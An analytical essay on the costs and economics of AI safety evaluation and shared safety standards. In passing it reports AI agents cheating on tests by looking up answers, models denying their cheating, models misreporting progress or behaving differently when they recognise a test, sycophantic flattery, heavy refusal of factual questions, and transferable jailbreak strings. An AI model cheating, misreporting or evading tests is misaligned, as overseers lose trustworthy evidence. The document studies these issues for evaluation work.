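Someone first has to build the test, which means writing the tasks, making sure they are solvable, and programming the scoring. The lab then pays for computing while the model attempts each task. A model may solve a task once and fail it the next time, so the lab has to repeat the runs to get a reliable score. People then have to interpret the results, partly by checking records of what the model did.

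If *N* labs share a test and each uses it on *M* models, the cost of testing one model is:

*B / (N × M) + k × r + i*

Here *B* is the cost of building the test, *r* the cost of running and grading all its tasks once, *k* the number of repeats, and *i* the cost of interpreting the results. Labs that share the test split only *B*. Each lab still pays for its own runs because it has its own models.

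The saving on *B* can be large. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL; Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2025) describes shared software for testing AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Setting up one agent test could take a person a week, even when someone else had written the tasks. HAL cut this to hours. The researchers also fixed bugs in widely used programs for logging and connecting to models, which helps even people who never use HAL. For this kind of work, the spillover θ must be close to 1, far higher than between shipyards.

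Running the tests can be expensive. HAL spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, each a single attempt at one task, using nine models and nine tests, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). The article gives cost estimates by the EvalEval Coalition, a group of AI evaluation researchers. The average run cost $1.84. One pass through GAIA, a test of general assistance, could cost from $7.80 to $2,829, depending on the model and its scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps).

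With eight repeats, the whole exercise would cost about $320,000. The repeats matter because agents are inconsistent. On one customer-service test, an agent's success rate fell from 60% on a single attempt to 25% when it had to succeed eight times in a row.

Ruling out rare failures takes even more runs, and sharing the test doesn't reduce their number or cost. To be 95% confident that a model misbehaves in fewer than 1% of runs, a lab needs about 300 runs without a failure, which would cost roughly $550 at HAL's average price. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 such runs, at a cost of about $55,000.

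Grading an evaluation can cost more than running it. In PaperBench, an OpenAI test, agents try to replicate 20 machine-learning papers. The runs cost about $8,000 in model fees. Grading them costs another $1,320 with a small model, or would cost about $16,600 with a stronger one. Because many groups could not afford the full test, OpenAI also made a version that grades the agents' code without running it. This version costs less than half as much, but its score does not show whether the code works.

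Even a correct grade can mislead. The HAL researchers used a language model to search their logs and found agents looking up a test's answers online instead of solving the tasks. They also discovered a data leak in one scaffold, so they had to discard results they had already paid for. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* adds that models with similar pass rates can differ in safety, since one may be more prone to disruptive actions or to misreporting its progress. So someone has to examine the records for each new model, no matter how many labs use the test.

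| Part of the cost | Example | What labs can save by sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Building | About a week of one person's time to set up an existing agent test | Most of it |
| Running once | $40,000 for nine models on nine tests | Only runs on models that others also want to test |
| Repeating eight times | $320,000 for the same models and tests | The same, since every repeat is another run |
| Interpreting | $1,320 to $16,600 to grade one pass through PaperBench | Grading software, but little of the judgment |

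### Cheaper scores and more expensive models

Running a test on the newest models has become more expensive, even though computing prices have been falling fast. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured both trends from April 2024 to November 2025. They multiplied the price companies charged per token (a small piece of text that a model reads or writes) by the number of tokens each model used on three public tests.

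They estimated the price of a fixed level of performance by fitting an equation relating the cost of a test to the model's score and the date. Among models that offered the best score for their price, the cost of a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on graduate-level science questions and 11.7 on competition mathematics. On a test of fixing software bugs, the estimate was 4.7, but it came from only 13 data points and its margin of error included a rise in price.

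Over the same period, the cost of running the record-holding model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. These rates are rough because each test had only five to seven record-setting models. Newer models are often larger and reason at greater length, so they use more computing power per question. Across all the models in the data, the average cost of running a test stayed level or rose.

Suppose testing this year's best model costs $1,000. Next year, a model with the same score might cost $100 to $200 to test, but the new record holder, which is the model a safety team mostly has to test, would cost $3,000 to $18,000. The unit cost of computing is falling, but scope is growing faster because each test uses more computing.

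Neither trend is strong evidence about whether the people who run tests are learning. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a factor of about 3 in the yearly price decline to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition between sellers.

Rising running costs would also quickly cancel any saving from pooling. If they tripled every year, the 40% that five labs save by full pooling would be gone in under six months.

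Expensive evaluations are still worth paying for because they can give warning while there is time to act. In the talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Cottier (2025) pointed out that an ability that is expensive to demonstrate today will soon be cheap for many people to use. Cottier estimated that thorough evaluation costs perhaps millions of dollars a year. Even $10 million would be only about 0.025% of Anthropic's annual spending on computing, at its rate for the third quarter of 2026, but it is prohibitive for a university or a small nonprofit. Sharing runs may therefore save money mainly for outside evaluators, while developers may benefit more from saving staff time and avoiding delay.

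### Shorter tests

One way to cut running costs is to use fewer tasks. This works well for tests made up of fixed questions, because a small share of the questions accounts for most of the difference between models. Researchers reduced the computing needed for HELM, a large collection of such tests, by 100 to 200 times and still got nearly the same ranking of models. Hugging Face reports that the best reduction so far for agent tests is only 2 to 3.5 times. Agent tests have fewer tasks, and each task is a long sequence of steps that can't be shortened without changing the task. For tests in which the agent has to train a model, there is no general method for reducing the computing needed.

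The agent figure comes from *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026), which kept only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents had solved. A task with pass rate *p* gives information about an agent's ability in proportion to *p* × (1 − *p*), which is greatest when *p* is one half and zero when every agent or no agent solves the task. Dropping the tasks outside the 30% to 70% range shortened the tests by 44% to 70%, which makes them about 1.8 to 3.3 times cheaper, and the short versions still put about 90% of pairs of agents in the right order.

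Short tests were much worse at predicting an agent's actual score than at ranking agents. They explained 90% of the variation in full scores in one kind of trial but only 54% in another. A ranking is enough for a buyer choosing between two agents, but a lab applying a safety threshold needs the score itself, because it has to know whether its model can do something dangerous, regardless of how rival models perform.

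The method also discards tasks that no earlier agent could solve, which are the ones most likely to reveal a new and dangerous ability. Ndzomga recommends returning to the full test after a major jump in capability, which is when a developer most needs a safety test. Short versions are better suited to routine checks between releases.

### One run for several organizations

Organizations often pay separately to run the same test on the same model. A developer runs it, a university group reproduces part of the run, an auditor checks the versions it cares about, and a journalist checks a leaderboard. Hugging Face uses this example to argue that organizations should publish complete records of their runs.

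PaperBench illustrates how much shared evaluation protocols could save. One run of the benchmark costs about $9,500, so four organizations that each run it spend $38,000. If the developer instead ran it once and published the logs, the other three could check the results rather than trust them. Each would regrade the logs for $1,320 and rerun two of the 20 papers for $950. The total would be $16,310, or 57% less.

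The four organizations could also keep spending $38,000 and pool their logs. Each would then have four repeats instead of one, which halves the random error in the score. This may be the better choice for safety tests, because if all four rely on one run, a bug in that run misleads all of them. The common design of the Liberty ships similarly exposed every yard to the same weaknesses.

Reusing a run requires detailed logs in a format that others can read. AISI's Inspect, released in 2024, is an open-source framework for writing and running evaluations. Its logs record the task, the model, the software versions, the settings and what happened in each attempt. Other frameworks record different things in different formats. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu et al., 2026) therefore introduced a common format for results, with programs that convert logs from Inspect and two other popular frameworks.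 By May 2026 its public collection contained more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models. The paper estimates that repeating all those evaluations would cost between $4,000 and $370,000, depending on which models one assumes. The estimate leaves out the extra cost of agent tests.

Most of the collection isn't yet good enough to replace a new run. For 98% of the results, nobody recorded which service ran the model, although the same model can give different answers on different services. Averaged over the 31 formats in the collection, only 23% of results include the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. Such details can change scores substantially. One version of Meta's Llama model scored 63.7 on a well-known test in one framework and 48.8 in another.

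Batzner and colleagues also reran 14 tests on three models and compared the answers with the published ones. They could not compare the answers on one test because the software had selected different examples under the same recipe. On another, the official record for one family of models contained only empty answers, all scored as zero. A common format made these faults visible, but not always their causes.

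Hugging Face claims that using each expensive run twice would save more than all compression techniques combined. That is doubtful for agent tests, since using each run twice would halve their cost and short versions already save at least about that much. The claim is more plausible for tests in which the agent trains a model, and for safety thresholds, where a short version is not good enough.

Developers will save less than this example suggests. Most of the models they need to test are unreleased, so nobody else has logs they could reuse. Five developers that exchanged all their logs would learn a lot about each other's models, but each would still have to pay for every run on its own models.

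### How much computing the model may use

An evaluation protocol has to fix a computing budget, or two labs could get different scores for the same model. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising agents' token limit from 1 million to 10 million improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%. About 8% of AISI's narrow cybersecurity tasks were solvable only with 10 million tokens or more. No model could complete a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours when the limit was below 30 million tokens.

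AISI also estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best models on cybersecurity tasks, the horizon was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so testing with a low token limit also understates progress from one model to the next. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier AISI study with the security company Irregular, likewise concluded that testers need large token budgets.

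These findings allow an estimate of how fast the cost of testing should grow. AISI found that the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in proportion to the length of the task, or somewhat more slowly. It had earlier estimated that time horizons in cybersecurity were doubling every 4.7 months, or growing almost sixfold each year. A lab testing its models at the limit of their ability would therefore need 3.5 to 6 times as many tokens each year as the year before. Token prices would have to fall just as fast to keep the cost from rising.

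If developers agreed on a limit of 2.5 million tokens and never changed it, their test would become cheaper every year, but it would also understate each new model's abilities by more than it did the previous model's. The savings would come from worse testing, even though they would look like learning on paper.

A better protocol would have every lab run the test at the same small compute budget, to compare models, and then raise the limit until the score stopped improving. On a set of health questions, every model that AISI tested stopped improving within its usual budget, so a higher limit would not have helped. Brown's *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* also recommends plotting performance against compute instead of reporting a single score.

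Labs may be able to estimate part of that curve with little compute. A full evaluation in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* consists of 5 runs on each of 107 tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per run, or as many as 27 billion tokens for one model. Fits to 20 runs capped at 1 million tokens could distinguish successive generations of models. However, they could not predict well which new tasks a new model would be able to solve, which matters more to a safety team.

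### How a shared test wears out

A test becomes less useful as models improve, unlike a shipyard's crane, which was as useful for the hundredth ship as for the tenth. Sharing a test can make it lose its usefulness faster.

The most visible problem is saturation. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a test saturated when the best models score near its ceiling and their scores are too close to tell apart. Their saturation index is exp(−*R*²), where *R* is the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores divided by the gap's statistical uncertainty. If the gap is 2 points and the uncertainty is 4, *R* is 0.5 and the index is 0.78, which counts as high. By this measure, nearly half of 60 popular language tests showed saturation, and older tests did so more often.

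That share depends on how the index treats uncertainty. When the researchers changed their assumptions, the order of the tests stayed much the same, but more than half changed category. They also found that keeping a test's questions private did little to prevent saturation, while having experts write the questions helped. Only four of the 60 tests were private, so the evidence on privacy is limited.

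Safety tests can go from too hard to too easy in one generation of models. In December 2026, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) described a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which was AISI's hardest so far and had no deliberately planted way in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 tests on it. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an unrelated technical fault stopped the last one, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol completed none. The models ran without their usual cybersecurity safeguards. The result is an important warning about what the new models can do, but it leaves little room to measure how much better the next model is.

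Once every new model passes a test of dangerous ability, the test is saturated. A lab can then assume that the next model has the ability too, skip the test, and spend the money on checking safeguards. This is one of the few natural ways for the scope of evaluation to shrink.

A test can also become less useful because models have seen the answers, since tasks or logs posted online can end up in training data. Amin Karbasi of Cisco told Axios that when everyone scores 95% on a test, companies may be training on it (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). Publishing complete logs therefore makes a run reusable but the test less trustworthy. Models also increasingly recognize when they are being tested, according to Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher. A model that behaves well because it has recognized a test may behave differently in real use. A test that many labs run,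 discuss and publish seems likely to become easier to recognize.

Replacements are getting more expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, one that would require models to find and exploit serious unpublished vulnerabilities. To build it responsibly, EquiStamp would have to buy information about such vulnerabilities for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million, enough to repeat the whole HAL exercise 25 to 50 times.

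Suppose this test costs $1.5 million and lasts a year, during which each lab uses it on four models. A lab that builds it alone pays $375,000 per model. If five labs share it, the cost falls to $75,000 per model. If sharing makes the test stop being useful after six months, the cost rises to $150,000 per model, which is still much cheaper than building alone. In general, sharing among *N* labs saves money as long as the test keeps more than 1/*N* of its normal life, or 20% with five labs.

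That is a strong reason to share the most expensive tests, though not every lab needs a copy. One trusted organization could keep the tasks secret and run them for everyone. The US government has moved in this direction for cybersecurity. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reported that federal agencies had until August 1 to establish a classified process for measuring what frontier models can do.

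The software that runs evaluation tasks lasts much longer than the tasks do. In the car plant that Levitt and colleagues studied, methods carried over to new workers far better than to new products. A common framework such as Inspect can keep its value while the tasks inside it change, so labs should put most of their joint effort into the framework.

Some outside testers told Axios that they now get days to study a model before release, down from weeks. HAL cut running time from weeks to hours by spreading its runs over hundreds of virtual machines, but that doesn't help testers whose access is capped. Several testers often have to share one connection with a usage limit, so they can't run large tests before release. A developer could fix this at little cost by raising the limit.

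### Tests that organizations have run in common

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and published the results that August. The exercise gave each company an outside check on its models, but it did not make testing cheaper, because both companies did this work on top of their own. It also showed how closely a test can fit its maker's models. In one OpenAI test of factual accuracy, Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions, so they made few errors but gave few useful answers. The scoring of refusals determines whether that is a good result, and the two companies would have to agree on it before replacing their separate tests with a common one.

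Government institutes have worked together more closely. The British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024. The following month, an international network of such institutes reported its first joint exercise, in which several countries ran the same tests on one of Meta's Llama models. Later exercises covered more languages and AI agents. The institutes used these later exercises mainly to compare methods, and found that small differences in setup could change the results. Agreeing on a method takes time at first, and is worthwhile only if the institutes then accept each other's results.

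The company Gray Swan has gone furthest in running the same tests on every lab's models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, publishes results from 17 tests in 78 reports on individual models. Gray Swan writes the tests, runs them on new releases and keeps the tasks private so that they stay out of training data. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this test uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times.

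GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, while Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. With gaps this wide, a buyer needs few repeats to tell the best models from the worst, though telling 0.8% from 0.4% would take thousands of runs.

This arrangement resembles EDF more than the American utilities, since one team repeats the same work. Gray Swan has run its test of safeguards against chemical weapons on 54 models. If the learning rate were 20%, the last test would have cost about 28% as much as the first. If five labs had each tested a fifth of the models, each lab's last test would have cost about 46% as much as its first. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why a central tester could do the work more cheaply than five separate teams, even if the teams had the same files.

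InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reported that the tracker aims to help developers set common safety standards. So far it adds to total testing, because Gray Swan measures released models and developers need results before release. A central tester would save developers money only if it had early access to their models and they stopped running the tests it took over. They would also have to pay the tester, and the price of outside audits is a separate problem.

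### Automating the work

AI models can already do much of the routine work of evaluation, such as reading logs. HAL's logs contain 2.5 billion tokens, and a person reading full-time would need about six years to read a tenth of them. At a mid-range price of $3 per million tokens, a model can read them all for about $7,500. This lowers the cost of reviewing logs, which sharing a test does little to reduce.

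Batzner and colleagues assume that using a model as the grader adds 60% to the number of tokens an evaluation uses. At their mid-range prices, that raises the cost of testing one model on 1,000 short questions from $0.60 to $0.96, which is still far less than a person would charge to read the answers.

Models might also help to build tests. Axios reported that when Canal raised the problem of buying vulnerabilities, one AI company replied that its model could find new ones on the open internet. This would replace a purchase of $50,000 or more with some computing, but the model would be searching for weaknesses in other people's systems. The danger is real, since the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face happened during a cybersecurity test.

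Deciding what to measure is likely to be harder to automate than fixing a known failure. An agent can work on a fix by testing an idea, checking the score and trying again, but it has no score for whether a test measures the right danger.

Automation will therefore probably reduce the cost of running tests, grading answers and searching logs well before it reduces the cost of that decision. As the routine work gets cheaper, expert judgment will account for a growing share of the remaining cost.

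Cheap automated research could also make tests less useful sooner. An agent that tries hundreds of fixes and keeps the one with the best score may choose one that suits the test but does little for the underlying problem. This has much the same effect as training on the test, and it would affect every lab that relied on the same protocol. Labs would need to keep some tests out of the agents' reach and use them sparingly, only to check whether an apparent improvement was real.

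## Common design standards for models and safeguards

A lab can quickly copy another lab's test, but copying how it builds a safeguard is harder because much of what makes a design work comes from failed attempts and small adjustments that its engineers never wrote down. A design standard can transfer some of that knowledge. How much it saves depends on how much rival labs already learn from each other and how long the knowledge stays useful.

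### How much chip makers learned from each other

Memory chips provide some of the best measurements of learning between competitors. Production of a new chip starts badly. As much as 90% of early output can be defective, and with experience that share can fall below 10%, which makes each working chip much cheaper. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, followed 32 firms through seven generations of memory chips between 1974 and 1992. They defined a firm's experience as

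*E = own output + α × output of other firms in the same country + γ × output of firms abroad*

where every output is a cumulative total. The fractions α and γ do the same job as the spillover θ in the pooling example. They averaged 0.28 and 0.32, so a chip made by a rival taught a firm a little less than a third as much as a chip of its own, and it made no visible difference which country the rival was in. The learning rate averaged about 20%.

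Irwin and Klenow had no cost data, so they inferred costs from prices and market shares, using a standard model of competition and an assumption about how strongly buyers respond to price. The spillover falls to about 0.2 if buyers are less responsive and rises to nearly 0.4 if they are more responsive, so a third is a reasonable but imprecise summary. When they allowed for improvements that came with time rather than output, the learning rate dropped to 1% for one type of chip and 7% for another, although the average hardly changed.

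In the pooling example, a spillover of a third saved five labs about 24%. But the chip makers learned from each other even while competing hard. Irwin and Klenow could not tell how the knowledge spread, but suggested joint ventures and engineers changing jobs or trading information as possible channels. A design standard for AI labs should therefore be credited only with the spillover it adds beyond what such channels already provide.

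Suppliers and customers may also spread knowledge between labs. Goldberg and Juhász also find large international spillovers in chip making, and think companies dealing with several chip factories probably carried knowledge between them. A firm that sells safeguards or security reviews to several AI labs could do the same.

Sharing works best when both sides measure the same things. Irwin and Klenow quote IBM engineers who made the same memory chip in Germany and Vermont. The two plants regularly compared their defects cause by cause, and the share of working chips rose at both. But *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* reports that part of what a firm learns while developing a process is specific to the original site and is lost when the process moves.

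Chip makers were much less able to carry experience from one generation to the next. Earlier experience made a meaningful difference in only two of the seven cases Irwin and Klenow tested. Experience from making one 4K chip was worth about as much as making 0.36 of a 16K chip, and experience from making one 256K chip was worth about 0.13 of a 1M chip. When the industry moved from 16K to 64K chips, seven firms with no experience entered the market successfully and five experienced firms left. If AI models are like memory chips in this respect, a lab could learn a great deal from its rivals about protecting this year's model and find most of it useless for the next one.

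### When to settle on one design

David and Rothwell (1996), in *Standardization, diversity and learning*, analyzed when the nuclear power industry should standardize its reactor designs. Building several designs early on shows which is best, while building only one lets firms learn from repetition. An industry that standardizes too early may repeat a poor design for decades, and one that waits too long gets little practice with any single design.

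An example with invented numbers shows what the choice to standardize depends on. Labs can protect their models with either of two safeguard designs. One design will cost twice as much as the other to give the same protection as models become stronger, but nobody knows which. In the first period, the labs fit safeguards to ten models. If they all use the same design, each installation costs 100. If they split evenly, each design gets half the practice, and each installation costs 125 at a 20% learning rate.

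In the second period, all the labs use one design. Installing the better design costs 64 if they used it on all ten earlier models, or 80 if they used it on five. The worse design costs twice as much in either case.

| Strategy | Expected total, 10 models in the second period | Expected total, 30 models in the second period |
|---|---|---|
| Choose one design now | 1,960 | 3,880 |
| Try both, compare them, then choose | 2,050 | 3,650 |
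| Try both, then choose without comparing | 2,450 | 4,850 |

(This assumes that using one design reveals nothing about the other, so labs that choose early have no reason to switch.)

Trying both designs costs an extra 250 at first and saves 16 on each later model, so it lowers the total cost only if the second period includes at least 16 models. The designs must also differ greatly in cost. If the worse one cost only 50% more than the better one, trying both would never lower the total.

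The most expensive strategy is to try two designs and learn nothing from comparing them. Rothwell (2001), in *Standardization, Diversity, and Learning in China's Nuclear Power Program*, made this point about China, which in 2000 had three reactors running and eight under construction, from suppliers in four countries. The variety was partly due to financing constraints. Rothwell thought it could still prove to be good experimentation if China later settled on one design, but only if it also had a program to learn from the differences, which might mean running the plants for a while before choosing.

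AI labs are close to the bottom row of the table. They have built different safeguards for years, but they seldom publish results that would let anyone compare what those safeguards cost for the same level of protection. A common way of reporting those results would be a better first standard than a common safeguard.

### What would survive a new model

The second period is long for some parts of safety work and very short for others.

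| Part | What carries over to a new model | What a lab has to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Structure, roles, definitions of thresholds | Deciding whether the model crosses a threshold |
| Safety case template | The order of the argument, up to the next threshold | The evidence |
| Misuse classifier | Written rules and most training examples | Testing, and any part that reads the model's internals |
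| Security controls | Nearly everything | Upgrades when the model becomes a more attractive target |
| Model documentation | The format | Nearly all the contents |
| Management standards | Nearly everything | Little |

Safety frameworks already have much in common, but they can define thresholds for the same risk differently. In the policies METR compared in December 2025, OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons concerned help to novices, measured against the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's concerned help to people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, and G42's concerned help to people with only introductory experience in biology. A study that recruited science graduates might therefore show whether a model meets Anthropic's threshold without showing whether it meets G42's.

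Agreeing on one threshold could save labs substantial money by helping them share a comparison group. Suppose each of five labs runs a study in which one group of volunteers uses its model and an equally large group works without AI. If the labs used the same threshold, tasks and recruitment, they could share a single group working without AI. They would need six groups instead of ten, or 40% fewer volunteers. OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline suits this arrangement because a comparison group restricted to 2021 tools does not go out of date when a better model comes out. But an unusually weak or strong comparison group would distort all five results.

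A common standard built from the best practices in every company's framework would clearly increase the scope of safety work at the typical company. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, mostly drawn from older high-risk industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice found among the twelve for each criterion would score 54%. These scores measure written commitments, which a company might keep badly or not at all, but the standard would add work even if companies followed it imperfectly. The extra work may well be worth paying for, but it should not be presented as a saving.

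Companies also have less to copy from each other where the work is hardest. Their combined best practices scored 75% in governance, which includes audits and who makes decisions, but only 39% in risk analysis. No company reached 25% for defining how much risk it would accept.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. A template supplies the structure. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans and colleagues, 2024) provides one for arguing that a model is not capable enough to pose an unacceptable cyber risk. The developer lists the ways the model could cause harm, chooses test tasks that represent them, and shows that the model fails those tasks. Labs could reuse the template for each new model that failed such tasks, but models no longer fail them. After GPT-6.2 Astra completed all twelve attempts on AISI's hardest simulated network,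 its developer could hardly argue that it lacked the ability. The developer would have to argue that safeguards prevent the harm, which would require a different template and much more expensive evidence.

The misuse classifier design that needs the least computing may be the hardest to share. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes separate models that screen the main model's inputs and outputs. The company trained them on artificial examples generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. In tests they cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, but they required 23.7% more computing. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a design that uses a fortieth of the computing of a simpler screening system. Part of the saving comes from small probes that read the main model's internal activity.

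A classifier that sees only text can, in principle, screen any lab's model, but a probe works only on the model it was trained for. Labs could therefore share rules, examples and the method for making probes, while each would still have to train and test its own probes for every new model.

Security is the best candidate for a lasting standard because model weights are a file, and most ways of protecting a file do not depend on its contents. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND, an American research organization, defined five security levels by the kind of attacker each should stop, from amateurs to the most capable states. Meeting a given level could become cheaper as labs repeat it. However, more capable models attract stronger attackers, so labs will also have to meet higher levels.

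### Formal standards and their delays

ISO, the international standards organization, and its electrical counterpart IEC published two general standards for AI in 2023. ISO/IEC 42001 describes how an organization should manage AI, and ISO/IEC 23894 deals with managing the risks of AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that both were written mainly for narrow AI systems. An auditor can certify a company under ISO/IEC 42001. The certificate does not lapse when the company releases a new model, because it covers the company's procedures, but for the same reason it provides little evidence that any particular model is safe.

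Agreeing on AI standards can take years, as it has in Europe. In 2023 the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for a set of standards by April 2025. The first draft for public comment, on quality management, came out in October 2025, and the two bodies then aimed to finish the main standards by late 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules that depended on them. These standards mostly cover high-risk uses such as hiring, while the most capable general-purpose models have a separate code of practice.

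A three-year standards process suits security levels and document formats, but it is too slow for a classifier that a lab has to rebuild every few months. For components like that, a shared software library that engineers update weekly would be more useful than a formal standard.

### Reusing an aircraft's approval

If most of a model is unchanged, a lab might save more by reusing its last assessment than by sharing anything with rivals. Aircraft manufacturers have long been able to do this. A regulator has to certify that the design of a new type of aircraft meets its safety rules before airlines can fly it, but a manufacturer that later changes the design can apply to amend the certificate instead of starting again.

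Under the American rule, a changed aircraft must by default meet the latest requirements. The manufacturer can follow older ones if the change is not significant, for parts the change does not affect, or where meeting the latest requirements would be impractical or add little safety. A change is significant if, among other things, it invalidates the assumptions behind the original approval.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first certified the Boeing 737 in 1967, and in March 2017 it approved the 737 MAX as an amendment to the same certificate, which saved Boeing a great deal of work. Boeing also had a commercial reason to keep the MAX similar to earlier 737s, because pilots of those planes could then switch to it without training in a simulator. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the MAX required simulator training.

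The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS to push it down again. In the original design, MCAS worked only in rare high-speed maneuvers and moved the horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees. Boeing later extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees per activation. It could activate repeatedly, and it relied on a single sensor to measure the angle between the wing and the airflow. Some FAA officials responsible for the approval did not know how powerful it had become, and the pilots' manual did not describe it. Faulty sensor readings activated it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

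Reusing the old approval helped hide the fault, though it did not create it. Boeing and the FAA concentrated on what was new, and MCAS looked like a small addition to a familiar control system. In October 2019, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of regulators, recommended that regulators judge every change by its effect on the whole aircraft.

Anthropic used a similar form of approval in August 2025 for Claude Opus 4.1, an update to Claude Opus 4. Its policy at the time required a full assessment if a model was notably more capable than the last one fully assessed. Anthropic defined this as an improvement equivalent to at least four times as much computing, measured by automated tests in risky areas. Six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements could also trigger an assessment. According to the *System Card Addendum* for Opus 4.1, the update met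 neither condition. Anthropic ran a smaller set of tests anyway and kept the safeguards it had applied to Opus 4.

The policy was right to compare new models with the last fully assessed model rather than the previous one. If a lab accepted every update that was no more than 10% riskier than its predecessor, the risk could more than double in eight updates, even if no single update looked important.

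Both conditions concern capability, which is a weakness because an update can also change how a model behaves, or what it has access to, while leaving its test scores much the same. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT at the time, and found that it had started to flatter users and encourage their doubts and anger. The update had done well in OpenAI's usual tests, none of which measured flattery. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and withdrew it within days.

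A lab could guard against this by listing the assumptions behind each part of an assessment, for example that the model cannot send email, or that users see its answers before anything acts on them. After each update, engineers would check the list and redo the parts whose assumptions had changed. If an assessment had ten equally expensive parts and an update affected three, the lab would save up to 70% of the cost of a full reassessment, minus the cost of checking. The lab would still need to run some tests on the whole system, since the engineers who made a change are likely to miss its unexpected effects.

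### One safeguard, one weakness

If every lab used the same safeguard, an attacker who defeated it once could defeat it everywhere. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence for this. The researchers used open models to find strings of text that made a model comply with harmful requests, then tried the strings on commercial models. The strings worked most of the time on GPT-3.5 but only about 2% of the time on Claude 2. One of the open models was trained on ChatGPT's answers, which the researchers suggest may explain why the attack transferred so well to OpenAI's models.

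The benefit of separate safeguards depends on the kind of harm. Suppose each of five labs has a safeguard with a 10% chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five fail is 1 in 100,000, but the chance that at least one fails is 41%. If all five labs share one safeguard, both chances are 10%. Separate safeguards are much better against harm that grows with the number of systems affected, such as agents misbehaving at many companies at once, because all five are so unlikely to fail together.

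For some misuse, the shared safeguard is better. A person who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one model that will give it, so the relevant risk with separate safeguards is the 41% chance that at least one fails. A shared safeguard would attract more attackers because breaking it would be worth more, but in this example its chance of failure would have to quadruple before five separate ones were safer. Real safeguards fall somewhere between fully shared and fully independent, because labs already use similar methods.

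A common design can also lock labs into a method before anyone knows whether it is a good one. Ziosi and colleagues find no stable scientific consensus on much of frontier AI risk management. They sort its open problems by cause: experts disagree about what works, new practices conflict with established risk management, or companies fail to do what experts agree on. Detailed standards would help most when companies fail to follow agreed practice. Where experts still disagree, a detailed standard would make every lab adopt the same unproven method.

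Supporters of standards can reply that a standard may specify the result and leave the method to each lab. It might require a safeguard to stop 99% of a set of attacks while blocking fewer than 1 in 200 harmless requests. Labs could then keep different safeguards and replace a method as soon as they found a better one. But they would lose part of the saving, because five labs using five methods get less practice with each.

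Dividing the safeguard into parts recovers some of that saving. Gaynor and Bradner (2001), in *The Real Options Approach to Standardization*, argue that when the future is uncertain, a standard is worth more if it has many separate modules, because users can pick the best version of each and replace one without disturbing the rest. If three labs each build a classifier and an identity-checking system, and standardize only how the two connect, they can choose among nine combinations instead of three complete systems.

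A result-based standard depends on how well the result is tested, and tests of AI safeguards become less reliable as attackers and models improve. It also depends on the assumptions companies make when they apply it. For example, aviation rules required that no single failure be able to cause a catastrophe, but Boeing classified a false activation of MCAS as less than catastrophic because it assumed pilots would quickly recognize and correct the problem.

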